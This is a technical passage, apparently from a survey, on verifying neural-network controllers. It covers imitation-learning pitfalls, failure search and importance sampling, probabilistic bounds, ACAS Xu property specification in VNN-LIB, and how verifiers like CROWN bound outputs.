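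Those results assume that the controller can match the expert's action exactly most of the time, which is reasonable when it chooses among five advisories, but a steering angle will nearly always be slightly off. In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) proved that for continuous actions like this, the error in use can exceed the error on the expert's data by a factor that grows exponentially with the length of the run. For example, if each step multiplies a deviation by 1.1, a deviation of 1 mm becomes $0.001 \times 1.1^{100} \approx 14$ m after 100 steps.

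Surprisingly, their result holds even for stable plants, in which disturbances die out on their own. Their proof uses two possible plants, each with its own expert. Each expert keeps its own plant stable but would destabilise the other, and the real plant cannot be identified from the recorded runs. Sending no commands would be safe in both plants but would not imitate the expert. Any smooth, deterministic controller that imitates well therefore risks destabilising one of the plants. In a simulation of such a system, sending no commands eventually gave smaller errors than any of the learned controllers.

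The theorem has exceptions. Plain imitation works if the expert's runs are spread widely enough, and more complex controllers can avoid the bound, including ones that commit to several actions at a time. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) examines both remedies. But Simchowitz and colleagues show that if the plant itself is unstable, no method that learns only from recordings of the expert can avoid exponential growth in general.

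### Optimising against a learned plant model

An optimiser can also steer a controller into unfamiliar conditions when engineers use a learned plant model to search for the best action. Let $\hat V(a) = V(a) + e(a)$ be the model's estimate of the value of action $a$, where $V(a)$ is the true value and $e(a)$ is the error. The search picks the action with the highest $\hat V(a)$, which may be high because the action is good or because $e(a)$ is large.

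Suppose all the actions are equally good and the model's errors are independent and normally distributed, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The model is then right on average, but the expected error for the action that the search picks is about 1.5 with 10 candidates, 2.5 with 100 and 3.2 with 1,000. The chosen action therefore looks better as the search considers more candidates, even though its true quality stays the same.

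Errors that follow a pattern can be worse, because they can lead a search to inputs where the model is wrong. Suppose a planner uses the stopping-distance model to find the highest speed at which a vehicle can stop within 150 m. The model gives 40 m/s, but the vehicle needs 160 m to stop from that speed. With 210 m available, the planner chooses 50 m/s, and the vehicle needs 250 m. With only 80 m available, it chooses about 28 m/s, which is correct and within the training range. The planner chooses speeds outside that range whenever the model predicts that the vehicle can stop in the available distance, so the model's accuracy at ordinary speeds does not prevent these errors.

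Comparing models by their one-step error does not solve this. *Optimal Control-Based Falsification of Learnt Dynamics via Neural ODEs and Symbolic Regression* (2026) compares candidate models by their one-step error at sampled points and their error over whole simulated trajectories, where each prediction becomes the input to the next. The model with the lowest one-step error did not necessarily have the lowest trajectory error.

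One safeguard is to allow for the model's error when searching for failures. *RampoNN* (Tsujio, Al Faruque and Shoukry, 2025) represents the plant as a neural network plus an error term that never exceeds a stated limit, and uses this to look for failures in conventional control programs. A program with 5 branches running for 100 steps has $5^{100}$, or about $8 \times 10^{69}$, possible sequences of branches. The method computes bounds for whole groups of sequences, discards the groups that are certain to be safe, and searches the rest. On a water tank and a car engine, it sped up the discovery of failures by up to 98.27%. But it takes the error limit as given. If engineers estimate that limit from the same data as the model, it may be too small where data are missing.

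### Searches aimed at failures

Seeking extremes is also useful in testing. Falsification searches for a starting state from which the system breaks its specification. Manganaris and colleagues explain that this is easier than proving safety and requires fewer assumptions, because the search does not have to be exhaustive and can stop at the first failure.

To search for violations, testers need a measure of how close each flight came to one. For a collision requirement, they can score a flight by taking the smallest distance between the aircraft and subtracting 500 feet. A flight with a smallest distance of 600 feet scores 100, and one with 520 feet scores 20. A negative score is a violation if the aircraft are also at the same height. An optimiser can adjust the starting conditions to lower the score, while in random testing both example flights count equally as having no violation.

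Uesato and colleagues dealt with a harder case, in which a run either fails or does not. The final controller fails so rarely that there are almost no failures to learn from, but earlier versions, from partway through training, failed often, and those failures were already recorded. The researchers used those records to train a second network that estimates the probability of failure from the starting conditions. Their search draws many starting conditions at random, runs the controller only on the one with the highest estimate, and repeats until it finds a failure.

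They tried this on a simulated car, where hitting a wall counts as failure, and on a simulated humanoid that has to stay standing. The search figures are medians over five trained controllers:

| Task | Random testing | Guided testing |
|---|---|---|
| Car: runs to find one failure | 1,000 | 5 |
| Humanoid: runs to find one failure | 110,000 | 33 |
| Car: runs to estimate the failure rate | 11,000 | 750 |
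| Humanoid: runs to estimate the failure rate | 510,000 | 15,000 |

Guided testing reduced the number of runs needed to find a failure by a median factor of 198 for the car and 3,100 for the humanoid. It reduced computing time, including the time to train the second network, by median factors of 27 and 61. By the rule of three, a tester would need about 330,000 random runs for a 95% chance of seeing one humanoid failure, more than the roughly 300,000 runs used to train the humanoid. When Uesato and colleagues compared 50 versions of the humanoid controller by random testing, 36 never failed, so the test could not rank those 36. The version chosen by guided testing was more than three times as reliable as the one chosen by random testing.

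A guided search finds far more failures than ordinary use would, so the share of failed runs is not an estimate of the failure rate. The lower two rows of the table use importance sampling to correct for this. If $p(x)$ is the normal probability density of a starting condition and $q(x)$ is the density the tester uses, then each failure counts $p(x)/q(x)$ times:

$$\hat P = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}\,c_i$$

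Here $c_i$ is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. Suppose the controller always fails in a region that normally occurs once in 100,000 runs, and the tester draws from that region one time in ten. In 1,000 runs there are about 100 failures, each weighted by 1/10,000, so the estimate is $100/10{,}000/1{,}000 = 10^{-5}$, which matches the true failure rate.

The method relies on weak and strong controllers failing in related ways. If training removes the common failures and leaves an unrelated one, the second network will steer the search away from the remaining failure. The estimate is right on average as long as $q(x)$ is above zero wherever failures occur, but if $q(x)$ is tiny there, an estimate from few runs will usually be too low. Uesato and colleagues also tried replaying the conditions that had caused failures during training. For one humanoid controller, this found no failures because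 the controller had learned to handle those conditions, though it still failed in others.

More recent work tries to reduce the cost of each test or to control which failures the search finds. *Diffusion-Guided Search via Exponential Tilting (DiffTilt)* (2026) starts from a generative model of environments and the runs that take place in them. If $p(x)$ is the model's distribution and $s(x)$ scores how close a case comes to failure, the search draws from

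$$q(x) \propto p(x)\,e^{\lambda s(x)}$$

A larger $\lambda$ shifts more probability towards failures. If one case in 10,000 scores 1 and all others score 0, then $\lambda = 9.2$ makes failures about half of all draws. Of all distributions with the same average score, this one is closest to $p$ by a standard measure, so its cases are as ordinary as that average allows. Staying close to $p$ matters because a search for failures can easily find accidents that could never happen, such as a crash with a car that appears from nowhere. *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026), a survey, describes exposing failures while staying physically plausible as the central challenge for such methods.

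*SimFusion* (2026) combines a fast, crude driving simulator with a slow, detailed one, and uses a classifier to predict when the two will agree. Across three case studies, it found on average 2.1 times as many failures as the detailed simulator alone in the same search time. The gain was at most 37% when cars cut in and at most 20% for the FrenetiX motion planner, so most of the average gain must come from the third case, emergency braking. Any simulator can also miss failures that occur only in the real system. *Coverage Aware Active Evaluation for Failure Discovery with Paired Systems* (2026) therefore combines tests on a stand-in, which need fewer resources, with a few on the real target, and uses the differences between them to choose the next test. It also rewards variety, because a search that only pursues known failures keeps finding the same one.

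If any of these searches finds a failure, it is conclusive once testers reproduce it on the real controller. A search that finds nothing is much harder to interpret, because the result depends on how good the search was. The rule of three does not apply, because the runs are not independent draws from normal conditions.

### Whether a bound on the probability is enough

Some engineers would accept a small failure rate rather than require proof that failures are impossible. One argument for this is that the strict requirement is sometimes impossible to meet. Bak and Tran point out that a fast intruder that manoeuvres to hit a slower ownship can succeed whatever the ownship does. No controller can then guarantee that collisions never occur, so it is more useful to ask how much a controller reduces the risk. Another argument is that engineers usually model sensor noise with a Gaussian distribution,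 which gives some probability to errors of any size, so no bounded set of inputs contains them all.

Probabilistic verification tries to compute the failure rate with a guarantee. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation*, assume a Gaussian distribution over a network's inputs and divide the input space into boxes. A verifier, which is a program that proves properties of networks, labels each box as entirely safe, entirely unsafe or undecided. The probability of landing in a box follows directly from the Gaussian. Adding up the boxes gives a lower and an upper bound on the probability that the network behaves safely:

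$$L = \sum_{\text{safe boxes}} P(H), \qquad U = 1 - \sum_{\text{unsafe boxes}} P(H)$$

The program then picks the undecided box with the highest probability, splits it and repeats. To choose where to split, it samples points in the box and concentrates on those whose outputs are close to the line between safe and unsafe. This leaves large boxes where the answer is clear and small ones only near that line.

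Li and colleagues tested nine ACAS Xu networks on a requirement that, as they state it, forbids choosing "clear of conflict" under certain conditions. The network with the tightest result had between a 98.5% and 100% probability of a safe output. Another had between 92.3% and 97.2%, so at least 2.8% of the assumed inputs break the requirement. Seven of the nine networks had an upper bound below 100%, so they certainly violate it. Each calculation took between 47 seconds and about six and a half minutes on parallel hardware, while an older method that always halves the longest side of a box did not finish within two hours.

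Unlike the rule of three, these bounds need no confidence level, because they are proved rather than estimated from samples. But they are wide, with a gap of 1.5 to 7.6 percentage points between the two bounds for the ACAS Xu networks and up to 65 points for a rocket-landing controller with nine inputs. A tester who drew 200 random inputs and saw no violation could almost instantly put the rate below 1.5% with 95% confidence. Of the two methods, only sampling currently gives a useful number for rates of one in a million.

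The main objection applies to both methods. The failure probability is the probability of landing in the specification gap $G$,

$$P(G) = \int_G p(x)\,dx$$

and it depends on the assumed density $p$ as much as on the controller. In the stopping-distance tests, 0.1% of speeds were above 30 m/s and about 68% of those broke the tolerance, which makes a violation rate of 0.07%. If the vehicle moves to a motorway where 20% of speeds are between 30 and 40 m/s, the rate becomes about 14%. The model is the same, and the earlier figure was correct for the earlier roads.

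Engineers can measure how often different operating conditions occur, but this is hardest for the rare ones. If none of $N$ recorded situations falls in some region, engineers can conclude only that the region's probability is below about $3/N$, by the same rule as before. And when an attacker or a hostile pilot can choose the input, its rarity in past records doesn't make it unlikely in the future.

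Cleaveland and colleagues offer a partial answer. They estimate a controller's risk on a model of the system and then add an allowance $\Delta$ for the difference between the model and the real system:

$$\text{risk}_{\text{real}} \le \text{risk}_{\text{model}} + \Delta$$

For some classes of system, $\Delta$ follows from how strongly disturbances affect the trajectories. For others, it is estimated from runs of both systems, with a stated level of confidence. This works for a modest change, such as a real car that handles slightly differently from its simulation. For a large change, $\Delta$ becomes so large that the bound is useless. The estimate also requires runs from the new conditions, which engineers may not have before deployment.

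A failure rate is therefore a sound basis for a decision when the operating conditions are well measured and stable and nobody is choosing the inputs. Otherwise it helps to split the probability in two. For a bounded set $X$ of admissible inputs,

$$P(\text{violation}) \le P(x \notin X) + P(x \in G)$$

Random testing can show that the second term is small, but only for the distribution it samples. A proof that $G$ is empty shows that the term is zero for every distribution, including one an adversary picks. Engineers then have the simpler task of estimating how often inputs fall outside $X$.

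## Writing a safety requirement as a check over bounded inputs

To show that a specification gap is empty, engineers first have to write the requirement as a formula that a program can check. For a network $f$, it usually has the form

$$\text{for every } x \in X:\quad \mathrm{pre}(x) \;\Rightarrow\; \mathrm{post}(f(x))$$

$X$ is a bounded set of inputs. The precondition defines the situation the requirement applies to, and the postcondition is what the output must satisfy in that situation. Where the precondition is false, any output is acceptable. The check is open-loop, so it covers one output at a time and does not account for what the plant does next.

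### Where the limits on the inputs come from

Without limits on the inputs, many properties would be false only because of inputs that don't matter. The outermost linear pieces of a ReLU network extend forever, so a score that must stay below 1,500 will usually exceed that limit somewhere, perhaps for an intruder a million miles away.

Verifiers also use the limits in their calculations. The dominant method starts from the range of each input and works out a lower limit $l$ and an upper limit $u$ for the value $z$ that enters each ReLU. If $l < 0 < u$, a straight line bounds the unit from above, as Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, explain:

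$$\mathrm{ReLU}(z) \le \frac{u}{u-l}\,(z-l)$$

At $z = 0$ the true value is 0, but the line gives 0.5 if the limits are $-1$ and $1$, and 50 if they are $-100$ and $100$. Wider input ranges therefore make the estimate looser, and no such line exists if both limits are infinite.

Engineers take the limits from the system's sensors and from its operational design domain, the conditions in which its designers intend it to work. Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues (2024) give a simple example in *Vehicle*. A car drives along a straight road 6 m wide in a changing crosswind, and a sensor measures its distance from the centre line with an error of up to 0.25 m. A car on the road is within 3 m of the centre, so the controller has to work for every reading from $-3.25$ to $3.25$ m.

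Dethise, Canini and Narodytska, in *Analyzing Learning-Based Networked Systems with Formal Verification*, use the term "domain constraints" for limits that always hold in the system, such as a video player never holding more video than fits in its buffer. They distinguish these from properties, which a controller may violate. Their tool can infer domain constraints from training data by taking the smallest and largest value of each variable. These ranges miss rules that link several variables, so a verifier may return a counterexample that could never occur. They also exclude every input beyond the sampled values, where learned models are especially likely to go wrong, so engineers should compare inferred limits with the design domain before relying on them.

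### The ten ACAS Xu properties

Katz and colleagues wrote ten properties for the 45 ACAS Xu networks. For a property that applies to a single network, the last column gives that network's previous advisory and time until loss of vertical separation.

| No. | Situation | Requirement | Networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Intruder at least 55,947.691 ft away and much slower (ownship at least 1,145 ft/s, intruder at most 60 ft/s) | Score for "clear of conflict" is at most 1,500 | All 45 |
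| 2 | Same as property 1 | "Clear of conflict" does not have the worst score | 36, previous advisory a turn |
| 3 | Intruder 1,500–1,800 ft directly ahead, flying towards the ownship | Not "clear of conflict" | 42 |
| 4 | Intruder 1,500–1,800 ft directly ahead, flying the same way but slower | Not "clear of conflict" | 42 |
| 5 | Intruder 250–400 ft away, approaching from the left | "Strong right" | 1 (clear of conflict, 0 s) |
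| 6 | Intruder 12,000–62,000 ft away and at least 0.7 radians to either side | "Clear of conflict" | 1 (clear of conflict, 0 s) |
| 7 | Any position, heading and speed in the input range | No strong turn | 1 (clear of conflict, 100 s) |
| 8 | Intruder behind, on a similar heading, both aircraft at 600 ft/s or more | "Clear of conflict" or "weak left" | 1 (weak left, 100 s) |
| 9 | Intruder 2,000–7,000 ft away, ahead and to the right, both aircraft slow | "Strong left" | 1 (weak right, 5 s) |
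| 10 | Intruder 36,000–60,760 ft away, to the left or behind, both aircraft fast | "Clear of conflict" | 1 (strong left, 20 s) |

Several of these have no upper limits. *SpecRepair* (2021) restates properties 1 and 2 as sets in which the distance runs from 55,947.691 ft to infinity. *Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (2024) therefore intersects the set for property 2 with the network's own input range before checking it. Property 6 does have an upper limit, but at 62,000 ft it lies beyond the 60,760 ft that training covered.

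### Property 3 in the network's own numbers

In words, property 3 requires that if the intruder is directly ahead and flying towards the ownship, the network must not choose "clear of conflict". The network never sees feet or radians, because engineers rescale each input before training by subtracting a typical value $m$ and dividing by a range $r$:

$$x_{\text{scaled}} = \frac{x - m}{r}$$

The manual page CAISAR's *Functional properties of ACAS-Xu*, for a platform that runs several verifiers, gives the scaled limits for property 3. The constants below reproduce them:

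| Input | Physical limits | $m$ | $r$ | Scaled limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance $\rho$ | 1,500 to 1,800 ft | 19,791.091 | 60,261 | −0.3035 to −0.2986 |
| Angle to intruder $\theta$ | −0.06 to 0.06 rad | 0 | $2\pi$ | −0.0095 to 0.0095 |
| Intruder's heading $\psi$ | 3.10 to $\pi$ rad | 0 | $2\pi$ | 0.4934 to 0.5 |
| Ownship's speed | 980 to 1,200 ft/s | 650 | 1,100 | 0.3 to 0.5 |
| Intruder's speed | 960 to 1,200 ft/s | 600 | 1,200 | 0.3 to 0.5 |

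The same formula explains the strange distance in properties 1 and 2, 55,947.691 ft, which scales to exactly 0.6. The speeds of 1,145 and 60 ft/s scale to 0.45 and −0.45. Katz and colleagues probably chose round numbers in the network's units and then converted them to feet.

The five ranges form a five-dimensional box that makes up about one part in 40 million of the network's input space. A tester who drew inputs uniformly at random from the whole space would need about 40 million draws, on average, to land in the box once.

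A verifier searches for a violation. Let $y_1$ be the score for "clear of conflict" and $y_2, \dots, y_5$ the scores for the four turns, with the lowest score marking the best advisory. The search is for an input $x$ such that

$$x \in \text{box}, \quad y = f(x), \quad y_1 \le y_2, \quad y_1 \le y_3, \quad y_1 \le y_4, \quad y_1 \le y_5$$

The property holds if no such $x$ exists, and any such $x$ the verifier finds is a counterexample. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) explain in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that specification files in VNN-COMP, the annual competition for neural network verifiers, likewise define the counterexample rather than the requirement.

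A violation of property 3 must meet all its conditions at once, so one search is enough. Property 5 requires "strong right", and a violation occurs if any of the other four advisories scores as low or lower, so it needs four searches. Exact ties also need a rule. CAISAR's file uses $\le$, so a tie between "clear of conflict" and a turn counts as a violation. The Vehicle tutorial, which introduces a specification language through property 3, uses $<$, so a tie is acceptable there.

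### Families of property

Most published properties belong to a few families. The families differ in how many copies of the network the formula needs and whether the formula is linear, meaning it only adds variables and multiplies them by constants.

| Family | Condition | Copies of the network | Linear? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output limit | $f(x) \le c$ | 1 | Yes |
| Forbidden action $k$ | $f_j(x) < f_k(x)$ for some $j$ | 1 | Yes |
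| Monotonicity | $x \le x' \Rightarrow f(x) \le f(x')$ | 2 | Yes |
| Local robustness | Same action for all $x$ within $\delta$ of a fixed $x_0$ | 1 | Yes |
| Global robustness | Similar outputs for all pairs $x, x'$ within $\delta$ | 2 | Yes |
| Agreement with a reference $g$ | $\lvert f(x) - g(x) \rvert \le \epsilon$ | 1 | If $g$ is linear |
| Physical constraint | $h(x, f(x)) \le 0$ | 1 | Often not |

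Property 1 is an output limit, and property 3 forbids an action. Collins Aerospace contributed another output limit to VNN-COMP, for a network that predicts how much longer an aircraft component will last. When the sensor readings are within given ranges, the prediction must be within an expected range.

Monotonicity means that a larger input never gives a smaller output. A model of stopping distance should have this property, because a faster vehicle needs at least as much room to stop. The check compares the outputs at two speeds, neither fixed in advance, so the formula contains two copies of the network. One VNN-COMP benchmark requires monotonicity from networks that estimate how many results a database query will return.

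Local robustness concerns whether small changes to one chosen input point can change a network's output. Katz and colleagues tested it at five input points of an ACAS Xu network. At two of them, changing each coordinate by up to $\delta = 0.05$ could change the advisory, but changes of up to 0.025 could not. At the other three, even changes of up to 0.1 could not change the advisory. If these figures refer to scaled inputs, 0.05 corresponds to about 3,000 feet of distance, 18 degrees of angle and 55 to 60 feet per second of speed. A single $\delta$ therefore combines physical changes of very different importance.

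A robust output can still be wrong. Yang and Rinard (2019), in *Correctness Verification of Neural Networks*, point out that a robustness check doesn't establish the correct answer except at the chosen point. Robustness is undesirable near a switch between advisories, because a correct network must change its answer there. Global robustness has the same drawback and is much harder to check. Katz and colleagues could prove it only for small networks.

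Yang and Rinard instead check agreement with the truth. They divide all the relevant states of the world into small tiles and find the range of correct answers, $[l, u]$, and the range of network outputs, $[l', u']$, for each tile. The error anywhere in the tile is then at most

$$\max(u' - l,\; u - l')$$

Suppose a network predicts stopping distance perfectly, and one tile covers speeds from 20 to 21 m/s. The true and predicted distances both range from 40 to 44.1 m, so the error bound is 4.1 m even though the true error is zero. A tile from 20 to 20.1 m/s gives a bound of 0.4 m, which is enough to prove a tolerance of 1 m. Yang and Rinard applied the method to a network that estimates a camera's position from an image of a road.

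Physical constraints often require non-linear terms. The VNN-COMP benchmark ml4acopf uses networks that predict how to run an electricity grid. The power entering each junction must equal the power leaving it, every line must stay within its thermal limit, and generators and voltages also have limits. A network's prediction rarely balances exactly, so the benchmark checks whether the worst imbalance stays within a tolerance. The limits on generators and voltages are simple ranges, but the power-flow equations contain sines and cosines. The property format did not support these functions, so the benchmark's designers built the equations into the network file. The energy rule for a pendulum is also non-linear, because it contains the square of the angular velocity.

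### What VNN-LIB 2.0 added

Most verifiers now read properties in a common format called VNN-LIB and networks in a separate one called ONNX, so engineers can check the same network file they deploy. According to *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026), the first version of VNN-LIB assumed one network with one input array and one output array. To check monotonicity, engineers had to merge two copies of the network into a larger one, so the file they verified was no longer the one they deployed. Verifiers also could not reuse their analysis of one copy for the other.

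Version 2.0 lets one property refer to several networks, to values inside a network, and to several separate inputs and outputs. The label `equal-to` marks two copies of the same network, and `isomorphic-to` marks networks with the same structure but different weights, such as a controller before and after retraining. A verifier can use either label to share calculations between the networks.

The new version of the format defines its grammar and the mathematical meaning of every query. The old version left these open, so different verifiers adopted incompatible variants of it. The new version also requires engineers to declare the type of each number. Networks run with rounded numbers, but many verifiers calculate as if the numbers were exact. An engineer who declares the type `real` explicitly allows this and accepts that rounding may make the result wrong.

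Roy and colleagues' grammar includes addition, subtraction and multiplication, so it can express the pendulum rule, since a square is a product. The power-flow equations still have to go inside the network. Even when a property can be written down, there may be no verifier that can prove or disprove it. Ladner and colleagues report that all benchmarks in the regular track of the 2026 competition had a VNN-LIB 2.0 version, and that the tools could handle most of them.

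### When the property itself is wrong

Katz and colleagues checked property 2 on 36 networks and found counterexamples for 35 of them. They later concluded that this behaviour was acceptable. The networks strongly tend to repeat the previous advisory, so after advising a turn they may keep doing so even when the intruder is far away. An unnecessary turn is inconvenient but poses little danger when a slow intruder is more than nine nautical miles away.

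That judgement is plausible, but it came after the result. If engineers can excuse any counterexample once they have seen it, the property no longer constrains the network. Katz and colleagues had firmer grounds for their decision on property 8, where the counterexample showed that the network disagreed with the table it was meant to imitate. They planned to retrain that network. For property 2, they cite only the networks' tendency to repeat themselves.

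The choice of postcondition can reverse the result. Property 1 has the same precondition as property 2, and Katz and colleagues proved it for 41 networks and ran out of time on the other four. Of the 35 networks that break property 2, at least 31 therefore satisfy property 1. *Formal Security Analysis of Neural Networks using Symbolic Intervals* (2018) adds a property 12, which requires "clear of conflict" to have the best score under the same precondition. The 35 networks must break this property too, since each gives "clear of conflict" the worst score at some input.

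A precondition can also be too narrow. The aircraft in property 3 approach each other at 1,940 feet per second or more, so from 1,800 feet they meet in less than a second. A proof shows that the network still advises a turn at that point, but not that it did so early enough to help. The property also covers only half of the nearly head-on courses. It includes headings from 3.10 to $\pi$ but omits those from $-\pi$ to $-3.10$, which are just across the angle wrap. Property 4 requires a relative heading of exactly zero, so it excludes an intruder whose heading is off by a thousandth of a degree.

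In the extreme case, no input meets the precondition and every network passes. If someone entered property 1's minimum ownship speed as 1,145 knots, it would convert to about 1,930 feet per second, above the input range's maximum of 1,200. The verifier would find no counterexample because it would have no inputs to search. Engineers can catch this mistake by first using the verifier to check that at least one input meets the precondition.

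The choice of networks also matters. Katz and colleagues excluded three networks from property 3, all with "clear of conflict" as the previous advisory and at least 60 seconds until vertical separation is lost, presumably because flying straight on can be correct with that much time left. The Vehicle tutorial tests the property on one of these three networks, so the counterexample it reports is not evidence of a fault. The counterexample also has a heading of 3.0999973, slightly below the minimum of 3.10, so it does not strictly meet the precondition. VNN-COMP's rules for 2026 require a counterexample to satisfy the input limits exactly.

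### From physical requirements to network inputs

Engineers usually want to prove something about the whole system, such as that a car stays on the road, but a verifier works with a network's scaled inputs and outputs. Daggitt and colleagues use the term "embedding gap" for the lack of a practical way to connect the two. They divide the proof into three parts, which *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) also sets out. The first shows that the system is safe if the controller meets a condition in physical units. The second shows that a condition on the scaled inputs and outputs implies the physical one, and the third shows that the network meets the scaled condition.

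Their car in a crosswind illustrates all three. Let $p_t$ be the car's position, $w_t$ the wind speed, $e_t$ the sensor error and $s_t = p_t + e_t$ the reading. The controller uses the two latest readings to choose a change in velocity, $c$. Their model of the car implies

$$p_{t+2} = 2p_{t+1} - p_t + c + (w_{t+2} - w_{t+1})$$

With perfect readings and steady wind, $c = s_t - 2s_{t+1}$ would bring the car exactly to the centre. Suppose the controller always stays within 1.25 of that value. The sensor errors contribute at most $2 \times 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.75$ and the wind changes by at most 1 per step, so

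$$|p_{t+2}| < 0.75 + 1.25 + 1 = 3$$

and the car stays on the road. The physical condition on the controller is therefore $|c + 2s_{t+1} - s_t| < 1.25$ for all readings between $-3.25$ and $3.25$ m.

The network receives each reading as $(s+4)/8$. If $x_0$ is the scaled current reading, $x_1$ the previous one and $y$ the output, the verifier has to search for

$$0.09375 \le x_0, x_1 \le 0.90625 \quad\text{and}\quad \big(y + 16x_0 - 8x_1 \ge 5.25 \ \text{ or } \ y + 16x_0 - 8x_1 \le 2.75\big)$$

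Few road engineers would recognise this as a rule about staying on a road, or notice if one of the numbers were wrong.

In Vehicle, the specification language that Daggitt and colleagues developed, engineers write the condition in metres and add the scaling formula. The software produces the scaled queries and converts any counterexample back to metres. It also uses the same text to produce a penalty for training and a statement for Agda, a program that checks mathematical proofs. Daggitt and colleagues used Agda to prove that the car never leaves the road. Vehicle also stores a fingerprint of the network file, so the proof stops being valid if someone retrains the network. *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice* (2026) extends the approach to a choice of proof-checking programs.

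Vehicle can check only what its verifier, Marabou, can check. Marabou accepts only linear conditions, and it cannot handle requirements that mix "for every" with "there is", such as "for every state there is a safe action". Users must also state the requirement precisely, which is seldom possible for camera images.

The scaling formula can also be wrong. The Vehicle tutorial divides the ownship's speed by 1,200, while the limits in CAISAR's manual imply 1,100, which matches the training range of 100 to 1,200 feet per second. If 1,100 is right, the tutorial's version of property 3 tests speeds from about 953 to 1,154 feet per second and misses the fastest aircraft. The tutorial's comments also give distances in metres, although Katz and colleagues use feet. This does not affect the check, but a reader would think the intruder is more than three times as far away as it is. In a specification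 language, such mistakes at least appear on a readable line next to the physical quantity, where an aviation expert who knows nothing about neural networks could spot them.

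## How a verifier proves a property or finds a counterexample

A verifier takes a network, a box of inputs and a condition on the output. It proves that the condition holds throughout the box, returns a counterexample, or stops without an answer when it runs out of time. A sound verifier never proves a false property, and a complete verifier can prove or disprove every property given enough time.

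Most leading verifiers start by searching for a counterexample. If they find none, they calculate a bound on the output, and if the bound is too loose, they split the problem into smaller parts. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) describes this order for α,β-CROWN, the tool that won VNN-COMP in 2026. The search and the first bound are quick, but splitting can take a very long time.

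A network with one input and two hidden units is enough to show each step:

$$f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(x) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x), \qquad -1 \le x \le 1$$

The output is the distance of $x$ from zero, so its largest value is 1. The property to prove is that $f(x) \le 1.5$ throughout the box. In a network with 300 units, nobody can read the largest output off the formula, so the verifier has to derive a bound from the weights.

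### Searching by gradient

The search starts at an input in the box and repeatedly moves it in the direction that raises the output fastest. If a step takes the input outside the box, the search moves it back to the nearest edge. Starting from $x = 0.3$ with steps of 0.25, the search moves to 0.55, 0.8 and 1.05, then back to the edge at 1, where the output is 1.

That would be enough to refute a stricter property such as $f(x) \le 0.9$, which $x = 1$ and $x = -1$ both violate. Running the network once on either input confirms the violation.

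The search finds no violation of the limit of 1.5, but this does not prove the property. On a more complicated network, the search might have stopped at a minor peak. A search that starts at exactly $x = 0$ also never moves, because most training software sets a ReLU's slope to zero when its input is zero. Verifiers therefore search from many starting points at once.

For a requirement on several outputs, the tool first combines them into one number. For property 3 of the ACAS Xu networks, where $y_1$ is the score for the forbidden "clear of conflict" and $y_2, \dots, y_5$ are the scores for the turns, the search minimises

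$$m(x) = \max_{j = 2, \dots, 5}\,(y_1 - y_j)$$

Lower scores are better, so any input with $m(x) \le 0$ is a counterexample.

### Bounding the output

Interval arithmetic, the simplest way to bound an output, passes a range through the network one operation at a time. For example, if a network computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(x) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$ for $x$ between $-1$ and 1, each ReLU outputs a number between 0 and 1, so the sum lies between 0 and 2. The bound of 2 is correct but too loose to prove a limit of 1.5. The output could reach 2 only if $x$ were 1 and $-1$ at the same time, but interval arithmetic doesn't account for the two units sharing an input. In a deep network, this looseness builds up from layer to layer.

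Linear bounds preserve the connection. When the input $z$ of a ReLU runs from $-1$ to 1, the straight line that bounds it from above is $(z+1)/2$. Using this line for both units gives

$$f(x) \le \frac{x+1}{2} + \frac{-x+1}{2} = 1$$

The two $x$ terms cancel. Since 1 is below 1.5, this one calculation proves the property for every input in the box.

CROWN, the method at the core of α,β-CROWN, extends the idea to deep networks by working backwards from the output. Suppose the output is a sum of ReLUs with coefficients $c_i$, and each ReLU's input $z_i$ has limits $l_i < 0 < u_i$. Then

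$$\sum_i c_i\,\mathrm{ReLU}(z_i) \;\le\; \sum_{c_i > 0} c_i\,\frac{u_i(z_i - l_i)}{u_i - l_i} \;+\; \sum_{c_i < 0} c_i\,\alpha_i z_i$$

The verifier bounds a unit's ReLU with a line above it if the unit's coefficient is positive, and with a line below it if the coefficient is negative. The lower line can have any slope $\alpha_i$ from 0 to 1. A unit that is always active or always inactive within the box needs no approximation.

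Each $z_i$ is a linear function of the previous layer's values. CROWN substitutes that function, collects the new coefficients and repeats the procedure until only the network's inputs remain, which gives an expression of the form $a^\top x + d$. Its maximum over a box is easy to find, because each input with a positive coefficient takes its upper limit and each with a negative coefficient its lower limit.

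The tool finds the limits $l_i$ and $u_i$ by treating each hidden unit as the output of a smaller network and running the same procedure on it. Li and colleagues report that one backward pass takes about as long as calculating a gradient, and that a graphics processor can handle tens of thousands of boxes at once.

The α in the tool's name refers to the adjustable slopes. Their effect shows up in a lower bound on the small network. Since $\mathrm{ReLU}(x) \ge \alpha_1 x$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(-x) \ge -\alpha_2 x$,

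$$f(x) \ge (\alpha_1 - \alpha_2)\,x$$

With $\alpha_1 = 1$ and $\alpha_2 = 0$, the bound over the whole box is $-1$. With equal slopes it is 0, which is the true minimum. Any slopes between 0 and 1 give a correct bound, so the tool can adjust the slopes by gradient steps to tighten it.

Other verifiers push sets forwards through the network. PyRAT and CORA use zonotopes, in which each quantity is a centre plus multiples of shared unknowns between $-1$ and 1. If the input is $e$, the first unit's output is within $1/4$ of $e/2 + 1/4$, and the second's is within $1/4$ of $-e/2 + 1/4$. The $e$ terms cancel in the sum, leaving $1/2$ with an error of at most $1/2$, so the output is between 0 and 1, which is exactly its true range.

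### Splitting the inputs

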